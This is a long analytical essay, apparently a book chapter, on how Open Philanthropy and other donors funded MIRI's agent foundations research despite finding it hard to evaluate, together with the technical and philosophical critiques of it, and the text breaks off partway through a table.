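The reviews contain some evidence of mathematical opacity. Open Philanthropy struggled to find a reader for the self-reference paper, and two advisers could not assess its technique. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had failed to understand the result and had misjudged it. But these advisers did not assume that the work was poor because they had difficulty with the mathematics. The two who read the self-reference paper had doubts about its premise, which they understood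 well.

The reviews contain much more evidence of an unclear link to AI risk. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* followed the mathematics without much trouble, and even suspected that the proof was more complicated than necessary, but was "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind". The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* noted that neither the paper nor the blog post really explained how the work would make AI safer. Fallenstein and Kumar alluded only briefly to safety. Soares had predicted this fairly well, expecting all the advisers except Christiano to feel they didn't really understand why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty.

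After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* changed their mind about the subject and added a note about a connection they had not appreciated. A learning system can go wrong in unfamiliar situations because its designers assumed the wrong kind of model. They can instead allow for a vast range of models, but the system then lacks the computing power to use them properly and must take shortcuts. A theory of logical uncertainty might show which guarantees survive the shortcuts. The adviser found this argument only partly satisfying and still gave the paper a low rating.

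The same adviser had also listed some guesses about why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Soares more or less agreed with several of them but said they didn't capture his core reasons. He asked readers to imagine a function that takes each action available to an AI system and returns how good the universe would be if the system took it. The system needs an action with a high value but can't calculate the function in full, so the whole problem of AI can be seen as one of logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to pick the right function. He published this explanation in September 2016, after the reviews were finished.

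Other reasons were harder to put into words because, Soares thought, choosing which problems to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition. "Transferring the reasoning behind inchoate mathematical intuitions turns out to be really difficult," he wrote. He hoped the intuitions would be easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to. MIRI likewise offered two explanations for the reviewers' low opinion of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*. Its exposition might be weak, or the importance of the results might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone. Better writing would fix weak exposition, but if the second explanation is correct, a funder would have had to rely on MIRI's own judgement, at least for a while.

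Better explanations might also have left much of the disagreement in place. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* gave an example of the research they would rather see. Q-learning, a popular learning method, systematically overestimates how good its situation is, and researchers had recently corrected this in modern systems. Soares agreed that this was good work, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions that nobody could have answered by checking a proof: how hard it would be to make a very capable AI system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

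The secrecy around logical induction also affected the reviews of other papers. MIRI defended *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as steps that led directly to logical induction, which it considered more significant than either. The external reviewers had to judge the two papers without knowing about that result. Open Philanthropy knew about the result but expected to remain substantially uncertain about how impressive it was until MIRI wrote it up.

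## How funders treated research they found hard to judge

After reviewing MIRI's research in 2016, Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about it but limited confidence in its own judgment. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 and now had an annual budget of about $2 million, so the grant covered roughly a quarter of its budget.

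### Reasons for and against the 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger option mainly because of its doubts about the agent foundations research, but it had other concerns. It had made few grants in AI safety, so a big one might look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. MIRI had little contact with academia, and only one of its staff had much hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy also found MIRI's communication style "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic". It believed this had often led mainstream AI researchers to dismiss AI risk, or to avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

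It gave these reasons for making a grant anyway:

- Its assessment might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.
- MIRI added to the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety, and its unusual pessimism made their approaches more varied.
- The research might improve, particularly now that some staff were working on machine learning.
- MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support.
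- It had helped other useful people and organisations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality.
- It could put money to use at once.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask them for more.

That the research was hard to judge was one reason for Open Philanthropy not to offer more than $500,000, which would be wasted if the research was poor. But it also meant that Open Philanthropy might be overlooking something valuable. Traditional funders were unlikely to support the research, so if Open Philanthropy refused, perhaps nobody else would fund it.

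Open Philanthropy intended this benefit of the doubt to be temporary. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but to continue its support a year after that, it would probably need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case that the research was relevant, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

The exact sum is weak evidence of how much Open Philanthropy valued the research. It felt there was a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that would best signal its attitude. In Open Philanthropy's suggestions for individual donors that December, Dewey called the size of the grant "fairly arbitrary".

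### How individual donors reacted

In the autumn of 2016, MIRI was trying to raise $750,000 from its supporters. Four days before the fundraiser ended, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35–60% of what he would have expected based on past fundraisers. He worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would now cover MIRI's funding needs, or had read Open Philanthropy's grant as a signal to give less.

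In the discussion below MIRI's appeal, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, suggested the simpler explanation that some enthusiastic donors had become less so because a large, respected organisation had looked closely at the research and given a mixed verdict. Lewis agreed that the work was opaque to most people without a quantitative background. But Dewey had worked with MIRI before and spent 100 hours on the question. If even he remained unconvinced, Lewis thought, the more likely explanation was that the research was not very good. Lewis wanted to see good papers and recognition from other researchers before he would believe in its value. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

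The fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, and later gifts had made up the shortfall by 22 December. It was still MIRI's second-biggest fundraiser, and it isn't directly comparable with 2015, when MIRI ran two. The slow start fits Lewis's explanation but is not strong evidence for it.

Soares told Lewis that a risk-averse donor was right to wait for clearer successes. He also thought that a donor who was more willing to take risks, but not very confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions, might reasonably stop giving after learning that Dewey disagreed with MIRI.

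Dewey and Beckstead, who had led the sceptical review, both still suggested MIRI to individual donors that December. Dewey wrote that the uncertainty made it especially important for people to form their own views, and advised them not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence. Among groups working on AI risk, Beckstead put MIRI ahead of the Future of Humanity Institute, his former employer, because MIRI seemed to need the money more.

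Owen Cotton-Barratt, who knew several MIRI staff, did form his own view. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, he explained that no AI safety agenda, including MIRI's, convinced him, so he wanted researchers to pursue several. More mainstream work was growing quickly and mostly lacked people rather than money, while MIRI had just missed a fundraising target.

He had also talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years and could not always follow their intuitions. He counted this against them, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But after repeatedly failing to convey one idea to him, they succeeded more than a year later. He had once thought decision theory was pretty irrelevant to AI safety, and now he could see how it might matter. This gave him some reason to trust intuitions that they could not yet explain. Few donors could have used the same evidence,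 since collecting it took years of conversation.

### One reviewer and a much larger grant

In the summer of 2017, Dewey weighed the case for funding this research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI systems. He couldn't decide how much to give from that estimate alone, so he considered three other factors.

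The first was *field-building*. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. He thought other safety research would do this better than MIRI's, because MIRI's approach had won little support among AI researchers.

*Replaceability* favoured MIRI because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the problems it worked on, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. *Shovel-readiness*, or how quickly a project can use more money, also favoured MIRI. It could expand if it had more money, whereas much other AI safety work also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

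Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people could find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding MIRI to do more.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the 2016 grant. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it was also half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy's share of the budget therefore doubled from about a quarter to a half. A quarter of the larger budget would have been only about $625,000 a year. MIRI had to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere because Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding.

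The main change was that one machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and were considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the field in general. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

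On balance, its advisers' views still left the funder sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a funder can give far more without changing its mind about the most likely outcome. Suppose the research will be worth 100 times its cost if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If a review raises the funder's estimate of the chance of success from 2% to 4%, the expected value doubles, although the funder still thinks failure is 96% likely.

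The new reviewer was more enthusiastic than the earlier ones, of whom only Dewey and Christiano had assessed logical induction. The result had been confidential then, which made it harder to judge, but MIRI had since published the paper and the new reviewer could read it.

Open Philanthropy put weight on the opinion of a reviewer who could follow the mathematics and also knew machine learning and cared about AI safety. A logician or a theoretical computer scientist could have checked the proofs, but this reviewer could also judge whether the theorems were worth having. Very few people met all these conditions, which is why one person's opinion could make such a difference.

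Relying on so few readers is risky, because a funder that keeps asking respected researchers about a contested piece of work will probably find an admirer eventually. Open Philanthropy did not say how many others it had asked about logical induction. Outsiders also could not examine the reviewer's reasons, so they had to trust Open Philanthropy, which trusted its adviser's opinion of the reviewer. Open Philanthropy did say it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone. It also considered MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its shared values and its past work.

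Open Philanthropy's other stated reason for the increase was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would seem like an outsized endorsement. This reason was unrelated to MIRI and did not depend on anyone having read the paper.

Lewis lost his bet. Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

### Larger grants with less review

Open Philanthropy used a different method for its next two grants. A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers read materials from several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each member divided a fixed budget among the organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations. It used averages instead of seeking a consensus so that individual judgement would still count.

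Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it had found it hard to decide how much to give each organisation. It admitted that it was overseeing and vetting them less than it would like. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations.

The first grant under this system came in 2019. MIRI (2019) announced it as $2,112,500 over two years, on top of the last instalment from 2017. An addition that November brought the grant to $2,652,500. The 2020 grant was for $7,703,750, also over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote of both grants that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. It mentioned no new technical review.

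Because the grants overlapped, yearly support gives a clearer picture than the headline sums:

| Period | Open Philanthropy's support per year | Share of MIRI's budget | How it set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | about 25% | technical review, and a wish to signal limited support |
| 2018 | $1.4 million | about 50% | positive review of logical induction, and less worry about signalling |
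| 2019 | about $2.31 million before the November addition | no figure given | committee average |
| 2020–2021 | $4.38 million | about 60% | committee average |

The 2018 figure includes $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI to help programmers and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk. The other $1.25 million was half of MIRI's conservative estimate.

The 60% share in 2020 was roughly consistent with the preference for staying at or below half if Ben Delo's contribution is excluded. According to MIRI (2020), about $1.46 million of that grant was to come from Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had formed a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funders would have paid the rest, about $3.65 million a year, which is almost exactly half of the budget that MIRI's figures imply. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and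 other funders covered Delo's part.

Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI had more than tripled since 2018, although MIRI had announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private. If Open Philanthropy had simply paid less for research it could not assess, its support should have fallen. MIRI's rapid growth in these years probably explains much of the increase.

### What other donors relied on

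The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that makes grants on behalf of many donors, was unusually open about its reasons. In its *April 2019* (2019) report, Oliver Habryka recommended $50,000 for MIRI, partly on technical grounds. He had not expected anyone to find a method like logical induction, and he took its discovery as some evidence that MIRI's approach could make progress.

Habryka also supported the grant because MIRI's core staff had worked on AI risk when doing so brought neither money nor status, which he took as a sign of integrity. He thought they would often be right to do something strange even when he could not see why. He also cited MIRI's support from other funders, including Open Philanthropy. The grant was small because he thought MIRI already had solid funding.

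A year later the fund gave MIRI another $100,000. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner explained why MIRI was hard to evaluate. Much of its public work did not fit within an existing discipline, the case for that work depended on guesses about how AI would develop, and MIRI no longer published much of its research. She did not mention difficult mathematics. As evidence of quality she cited the team's record, some recent hires, and a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. She thus used the referees' judgment of one paper as a sign of how good the rest of the work might be.

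Habryka treated other funders' support as evidence in favour of an organisation that was hard to judge. When funders do this, support can attract more support, and a long list of supporters may rest on only one or two serious attempts to read the research. The decisions also depended on a small group of people. Larks, a pseudonymous writer of reviews for donors, noted in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* that Beckstead then ran the Long-Term Future Fund while also working at Open Philanthropy, and was probably the most important funder of AI safety.

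Larks tried to compare organisations by what they had produced for their money, but had to do it subjectively. In an extract on Giving Compass, Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on its particular view of AI risk, but wrote that MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. A donor can accept this argument, which is close to Dewey's point about replaceability, without reading a proof.

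The largest gifts came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. MIRI (2017) reported that its 2017 fundraiser raised about $2.5 million, including matching funds, from 358 donors. The total was more than four times that of 2016, while the number of donors grew by less than half, so most of the growth came from bigger gifts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was a major contributor.

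MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two much larger gifts. An anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017 gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Buterin gave another $4,378,159, which MIRI had not expected. The anonymous gift alone was larger than Open Philanthropy's four general grants combined (about $14.6 million).

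MIRI did not report either donor's reasons. Buterin was giving to several very different causes at the time, including research on ageing and coronavirus relief in India, according to a comment on *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*. Either donor may have read MIRI's papers closely, but there is no sign that a technical review decided these gifts.

After these gifts MIRI could go years without asking the public for money. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, around the time of its largest grant and largest gifts, so a shortage of money is unlikely to have been the reason.

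### How much opacity explains

The best evidence that MIRI lost funding because its work was hard to judge comes from 2016 and 2017. Open Philanthropy listed this difficulty among its reasons for limiting its support, and it gave much more after a reader it trusted praised the research. But the mathematics accounts for only part of the effect. Open Philanthropy also needed someone who could judge the importance of the theorems as well as their proofs, and some of the difficulty came from MIRI's request for confidentiality.

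Doubts about relevance probably did more to keep the first grant small, since Open Philanthropy gave its reservations about the research as its main reason for declining the larger option. Those doubts cannot explain the later increases, because Open Philanthropy still had them in 2017 and reported much the same pros and cons in 2019 and 2020. Its concern about signalling directly affected the size of the first grant but had faded by the second. Open Philanthropy also objected in 2016 to how MIRI communicated, but the effect is hard to estimate because it did not say how much this reduced the grant or whether MIRI had improved by 2017.

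Easier mathematics would not necessarily have brought in more money. One of the main reasons for supporting the research was the chance that the 2016 reviewers were wrong about it. If they were right, making the research easier to judge would have removed that reason.

When MIRI turned from research to communications and policy, it thought its new case might attract support more easily, partly because it was "a lot simpler and less technical". It also thought support might be harder to attract, since many of its past donors had been paying for research.

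In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million for the new work. In the online discussion, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was really asking only donors who were happy to pay for varied experiments, most of which might fail, in the hope of an occasional great success. The employee thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send less of their money to MIRI. MIRI wanted to be free to try things without justifying each one exhaustively.

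The reader objected that plenty of charities change their projects often and still tell donors which ones worked and how they know. The employee then gave a personal view of MIRI's record. In this view, the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. A big research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, the employee thought, but had produced essentially nothing. The employee offered no measure that a sceptical donor could use to check these judgements.

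MIRI was now raising money for work that people could follow without knowing mathematical logic, yet it still preferred donors who did not ask for measurable results. Agent foundations still has such donors too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for people deciding where to give, Zvi Mowshowitz still valued agent foundations research. He encouraged readers to use what they personally knew about people doing good work, and to be more excited about a cause the harder it was for big donors to understand.

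## What critics disputed

Most public critics of agent foundations argued that its theorems would not matter for real AI systems. They seldom claimed that a theorem was false, though one of the 2016 reviewers did find a gap in a proof, which MIRI then repaired. Mathematical opacity could explain this focus on relevance, because someone who can't follow a proof can still doubt that it is useful. But critics who understood the proofs and found them correct would also focus on relevance, since a correct proof leaves little else to dispute. Two kinds of evidence help tell these explanations apart: how well the critics knew the logic, and what happened in decision theory, where MIRI argued mostly in prose.

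### Critics who knew the logic

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2013 that MIRI's results came easily because nobody else studied its problems. He can be identified because another commenter addressed him by name. He was then a graduate student who had worked on verifying programs, and he later became one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers.

Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold a result of Christiano's on assigning probabilities to logical statements. Its supporters usually argued that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, so researchers should find out whether probabilities help. Steinhardt questioned whether this problem was real, since people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though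 no general method can settle such facts for every program.

A researcher who was writing up new results on the Löbian obstacle replied that the second example missed the point, because MIRI's problem arose for one particular kind of program, which rewrites itself and has to trust the result. MIRI was not arguing that some programs are impossible to analyse.

Steinhardt then described how such a program could decide whether to replace the routine that picks its actions. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list the transitions that might occur between them, including any it couldn't rule out. A computer can always determine whether the new routine eventually does better, because the question is now about a finite machine. Since the program chooses its own replacement, it can limit itself to replacements that are easy to check. More generally, it could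 accept any change that came with a proof of safety.

The researcher answered that MIRI had started from this last idea. Steinhardt assumed that anything provable is true, but the Löbian obstacle prevents the program from assuming this about a successor like itself. The program would instead have to study the successor's design in detail, and every later version would have to do the same for its own successor. Nobody could do that in advance for the millionth version, because neither the programmers nor the first version could understand its design.

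The researcher asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that made billions of small changes to itself while trying to keep its values. The researcher thought that ordinary careful judgement would not give enough confidence in each change, and that formal proof was the only known method that might. Steinhardt agreed that they differed mainly over whether some more human-like form of reasoning could be safe enough and also avoid Löb's theorem. His underlying objection was that MIRI's argument was very abstract and had no concrete examples, while every example he could think of suggested the opposite. The researcher could offer toy models in which the obstacle arose, but no realistic self-rewriting AI, because nobody knew how to write one.

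Although Steinhardt could follow the mathematics, it took several long comments to find out what he and MIRI disagreed about. The researcher suggested that MIRI might not have explained its argument clearly enough. A better explanation would have saved them time but probably wouldn't have changed Steinhardt's mind, since he still had his main objection at the end.

Christiano took a middle position. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of his result, and said that nobody especially wanted an AI system to prove things about its own algorithms; any justified belief would do, including one learned from experience. A self-improving system might therefore never meet the obstacle. But he thought there was still something to explain, because no formal framework captured a reasoner that trusts its decisions on the grounds that its beliefs match reality. Another commenter asked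 who cared, since an AI could extrapolate from its past behaviour as people do.

Someone else in the discussion illustrated the issue with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing it. The AI may also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module would presumably allow it to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, and a system could gain a lot from such changes. The Löbian obstacle becomes relevant when the AI tries to replace the safety module itself with something smarter.

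*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later post on LessWrong, came closer to rejecting the whole problem. It starts from the fact that the symbols of a formal system have no meaning of their own, so an agent needs a map from sentences to things in the world. The agent's reasoning is sound only if that map is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions from valid logic. No proof inside the system can show that the map is right, so every reasoner, including people, has to assume it is and test that assumption against experience. An agent that holds this assumption outside its formal system can accept a proof from anyone, including its successor.

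A reader replied that this agent could trust a successor that used only the formal system, but not one that also held the extra assumption, so it still could not trust an agent like itself. The reader repeatedly asked for a design of an agent that would behave differently from MIRI's. The post's author accepted Löb's theorem and all of MIRI's proofs and disputed only "their relevance". The author thought an agent that receives a proof need not care what else the sender believes.

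The reader seems to have the better argument. Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from checking a proof it already has. The difficulty is approving a successor before seeing the proofs it will find, and the post does not say what an agent should do differently then.

Other people who were comfortable with proofs doubted that MIRI's approach was the right place to start. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a safety layer that has provable properties and that people could use to force an AI agent to switch itself off. It calls another agenda, apparently that of "Embedded Agency", "highly speculative" because that agenda can't make the risk easier to manage without new breakthroughs on old puzzles such as self-reference.

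So people could doubt the relevance of the mathematics without finding it opaque. But these critics are a skewed sample, because a reader who gave up on the proofs would probably not have written about them.

### Dewey's doubts about applicability

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey agreed with most, and perhaps all, of MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident it was safe.

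He had trouble finding out why MIRI thought HRAD would provide that description. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments for the research, but the results neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded them. He fell back on the simple argument that people will not be able to intervene once some AI systems become capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, the argument goes, its designers will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

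Dewey thought HRAD was looking for a "complete axiomatic" description, a set of principles that fully covers some aspect of reasoning. He gave such a description about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems. He also saw HRAD's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. Given these doubts, he thought a mature version of HRAD had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe systems if hardly anyone did other safety research. He halved this to 10% because he expected other safety research to continue and thought it more promising.

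He doubted that HRAD would apply mainly because he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of learning were close to what MIRI wanted, but nobody seemed to have applied them to real systems, though two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. An ideal theory might also take too much computation to approximate, or lose its good properties when approximated. Even a correct description might not help, since someone could say that a neural network approximates Solomonoff's method when it predicts its next input and still not know how the network might fail.

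One way to test this objection is to apply such theories to current systems. Dewey thought an attempt would be very informative, and that a success was the thing most likely to raise his estimate. He suggested AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which in effect estimates the results of game-tree searches that would take too much computation to carry out. Perhaps a theory of logical uncertainty could help explain how it goes wrong.

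Dewey's preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Researchers would train an AI system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that it could reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. It would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, since even a rough model of people is enough to work out that they don't want to be killed. In unfamiliar situations, it would check with people and act more cautiously. If this approach needed the understanding MIRI was seeking, failures in earlier, weaker systems would probably show this in time. Dewey called these arguments "pretty loose" and was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not show up early.

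### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's simple argument a decent summary, but he wanted to clarify that "minor mistakes" meant ones that look small early in a design yet make the resulting system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought that if a careful team's project failed, the system would most likely either not work or be visibly misaligned, with nobody knowing how to fix it.

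He also did not think each problem MIRI studied corresponded to a particular disaster. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it. He thought AIXI's influence had been limited because it combined ideas the field already used. Better examples of useful basic theory came from Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

Dewey asked for one or two failures that HRAD would address. MIRI replied that a basic understanding of, say, how to reason about actions one will not take would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, which would make it easier to deal with deception, unstable goals and several other problems. This reply described how the theory would improve people's thinking about systems, rather than how it would apply to a system, as Dewey had asked. A critic can hardly test that claim before the theory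 is developed.

Another commenter compared HRAD to temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". When several processes in a program use the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers can write their requirements in temporal logic and then check the design against them. Temporal logic leaves out memory use, speed and the user interface, but it is still useful. HRAD might similarly produce exact requirements for one part of an AI system without describing the whole. Dewey found the comparison interesting. It avoids his objection to complete descriptions, although somebody would still have to show that HRAD can produce such requirements.

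### What the lack of advocates shows

Dewey argued that if HRAD were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates of it, particularly those who thought carefully about AI risk. Good basic science usually attracts some outsiders even when its style is unfamiliar, and a theory that applied to current systems would interest the people who build them.

The obvious reply is that MIRI explained itself badly and stood outside academia. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the lack of interest, but he gave three reasons for thinking that it didn't explain most of it:

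- The 2016 reviewers described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Some found the self-reference paper new and impressive. Reviewers who had been put off by MIRI's style would have been more dismissive.
- He knew the technical advisers well and was confident that their views came mostly from technical knowledge and research taste. Their assessment was probably his biggest single piece of evidence.
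- MIRI's other topics had done better. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify values and how to keep AI systems correctable, and Stuart Russell had made the alignment of AI with human values a central theme of his work.

The third reason is the most useful for judging the effect of mathematics, because it rests on a comparison of different topics from the same institute. MIRI was equally unacademic in all of them, so its manners and reputation can't easily explain why only some succeeded. But the successful topics were also closer to ordinary machine learning and needed less logic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliar mathematics from the effect of a doubtful link to AI.

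People had been making versions of this argument for years. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter said that experts in AI and theorem-proving had mostly ignored the Löbian obstacle or denied its importance, and that the most likely explanation was that MIRI was mistaken. Someone from MIRI replied that it had not tried very hard to reach those experts and had published nothing on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference. MIRI expected little interest because it thought AI systems that substantially rewrite themselves were at least 15 years away. By 2017 MIRI had published much more, so the continuing lack of advocates was somewhat stronger evidence than it had been in 2013.

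Several commenters on Dewey's essay thought he was reading too much into this. One, who had worked in machine learning for four years, said the field was simply not aware of the problems MIRI worked on. Another noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had a machine-learning background or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment, so they might share a blind spot. Someone replied that they could not think of anybody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The commenter who had raised the blind spot then named several other people from MIRI's research forum. They would have understood the work, but most had chosen to spend their time on it, so their approval would also have been weak evidence for a funder.

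Dewey did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind. A few months after his essay, Open Philanthropy based a much larger grant partly on the enthusiasm of one machine-learning researcher.

### Decision theory as a comparison

Dewey also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work. Yet the work had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would expect of very promising work. He was inclined to blame social dynamics and poor communication in this case.

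He did not extend this explanation to HRAD as a whole, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and approved. The distinction is fair, but the example still weakens his inference, because it shows that outsiders can neglect work he considered good even when they need very little mathematics to follow it.

Under functional decision theory, the rule MIRI favours, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of itself and in other people's predictions. People argue about the theory mostly through thought experiments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed a paper on it for a journal, published his objections in 2018. He discussed why the theory was struggling in academic philosophy separately from why he thought it was wrong.

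In 2019 another philosopher, William MacAskill, described a choice between two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will kill whoever takes it. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted left, there would be no bomb. The agent can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, the agent should still take the left box, because an agent whose procedure chooses left will almost always find that box empty. MacAskill thought it plainly wrong to choose a painful death to save $100.

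Supporters answer that the rule does badly only in the one case in a trillion trillion that the example describes. Someone who adopted the rule before the prediction would save $100 almost every time. MacAskill objects that the agent who can see the bomb is already in the bad case. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the action or the rule behind it.

Schwarz and MacAskill disputed the theory's claims, whereas the critics of Löb's theorem mostly disputed whether it mattered. This is some evidence that opacity affected the kind of criticism MIRI received, since critics engaged with the substance of the arguments written in prose. But the difference may also have arisen because a decision theory, unlike a proof in arithmetic, makes recommendations that a person can reject. Philosophers had also been testing decision theories on such stories for decades, so they agreed on what would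 count as an objection.

### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Some critics argued more generally that no exact theory of intelligence exists. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the opposing view "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this belief.

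Other people argued that Ngo had drawn the wrong lesson. One imagined two early groups of astronomers. The first insists that planets move in circles and that only the sizes of the circles remain to be found, while the second says that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors are the ones who discover how planets move. Ngo replied that planets happen to follow simple laws, whereas sociologists who want to know what makes people happy could spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

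Another reply was that a full account of how birds work is very complicated, but engineers needed little of it to build machines that fly faster and carry more. A designed intelligence might likewise be simpler than an evolved one. Someone objected that multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, shows the opposite pattern. The method taught in class takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices. Faster methods lower the exponent to about 2.8 or 2.4 but are much more complicated. If intelligence works like this, the best systems may also be the hardest to describe. A defender of theory answered that the simple method is good enough for anyone who only needs the time to grow as some fixed power of n.

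This argument needs almost no logic, so people could join in without reading MIRI's papers. It was also somewhat misdirected, because Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, said he did not believe in a true rationality or even a true notion of intelligence. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying that he did the research because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused.

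### Four arguments for the same research

Rice and Manheim tried to sort out what people were disagreeing about. They found four arguments, and a critic could dispute something different in each.

| Argument | What HRAD is supposed to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Useful knowledge about some safety topics, with no claim to be the top priority | It might speed up AI more than it improves safety |
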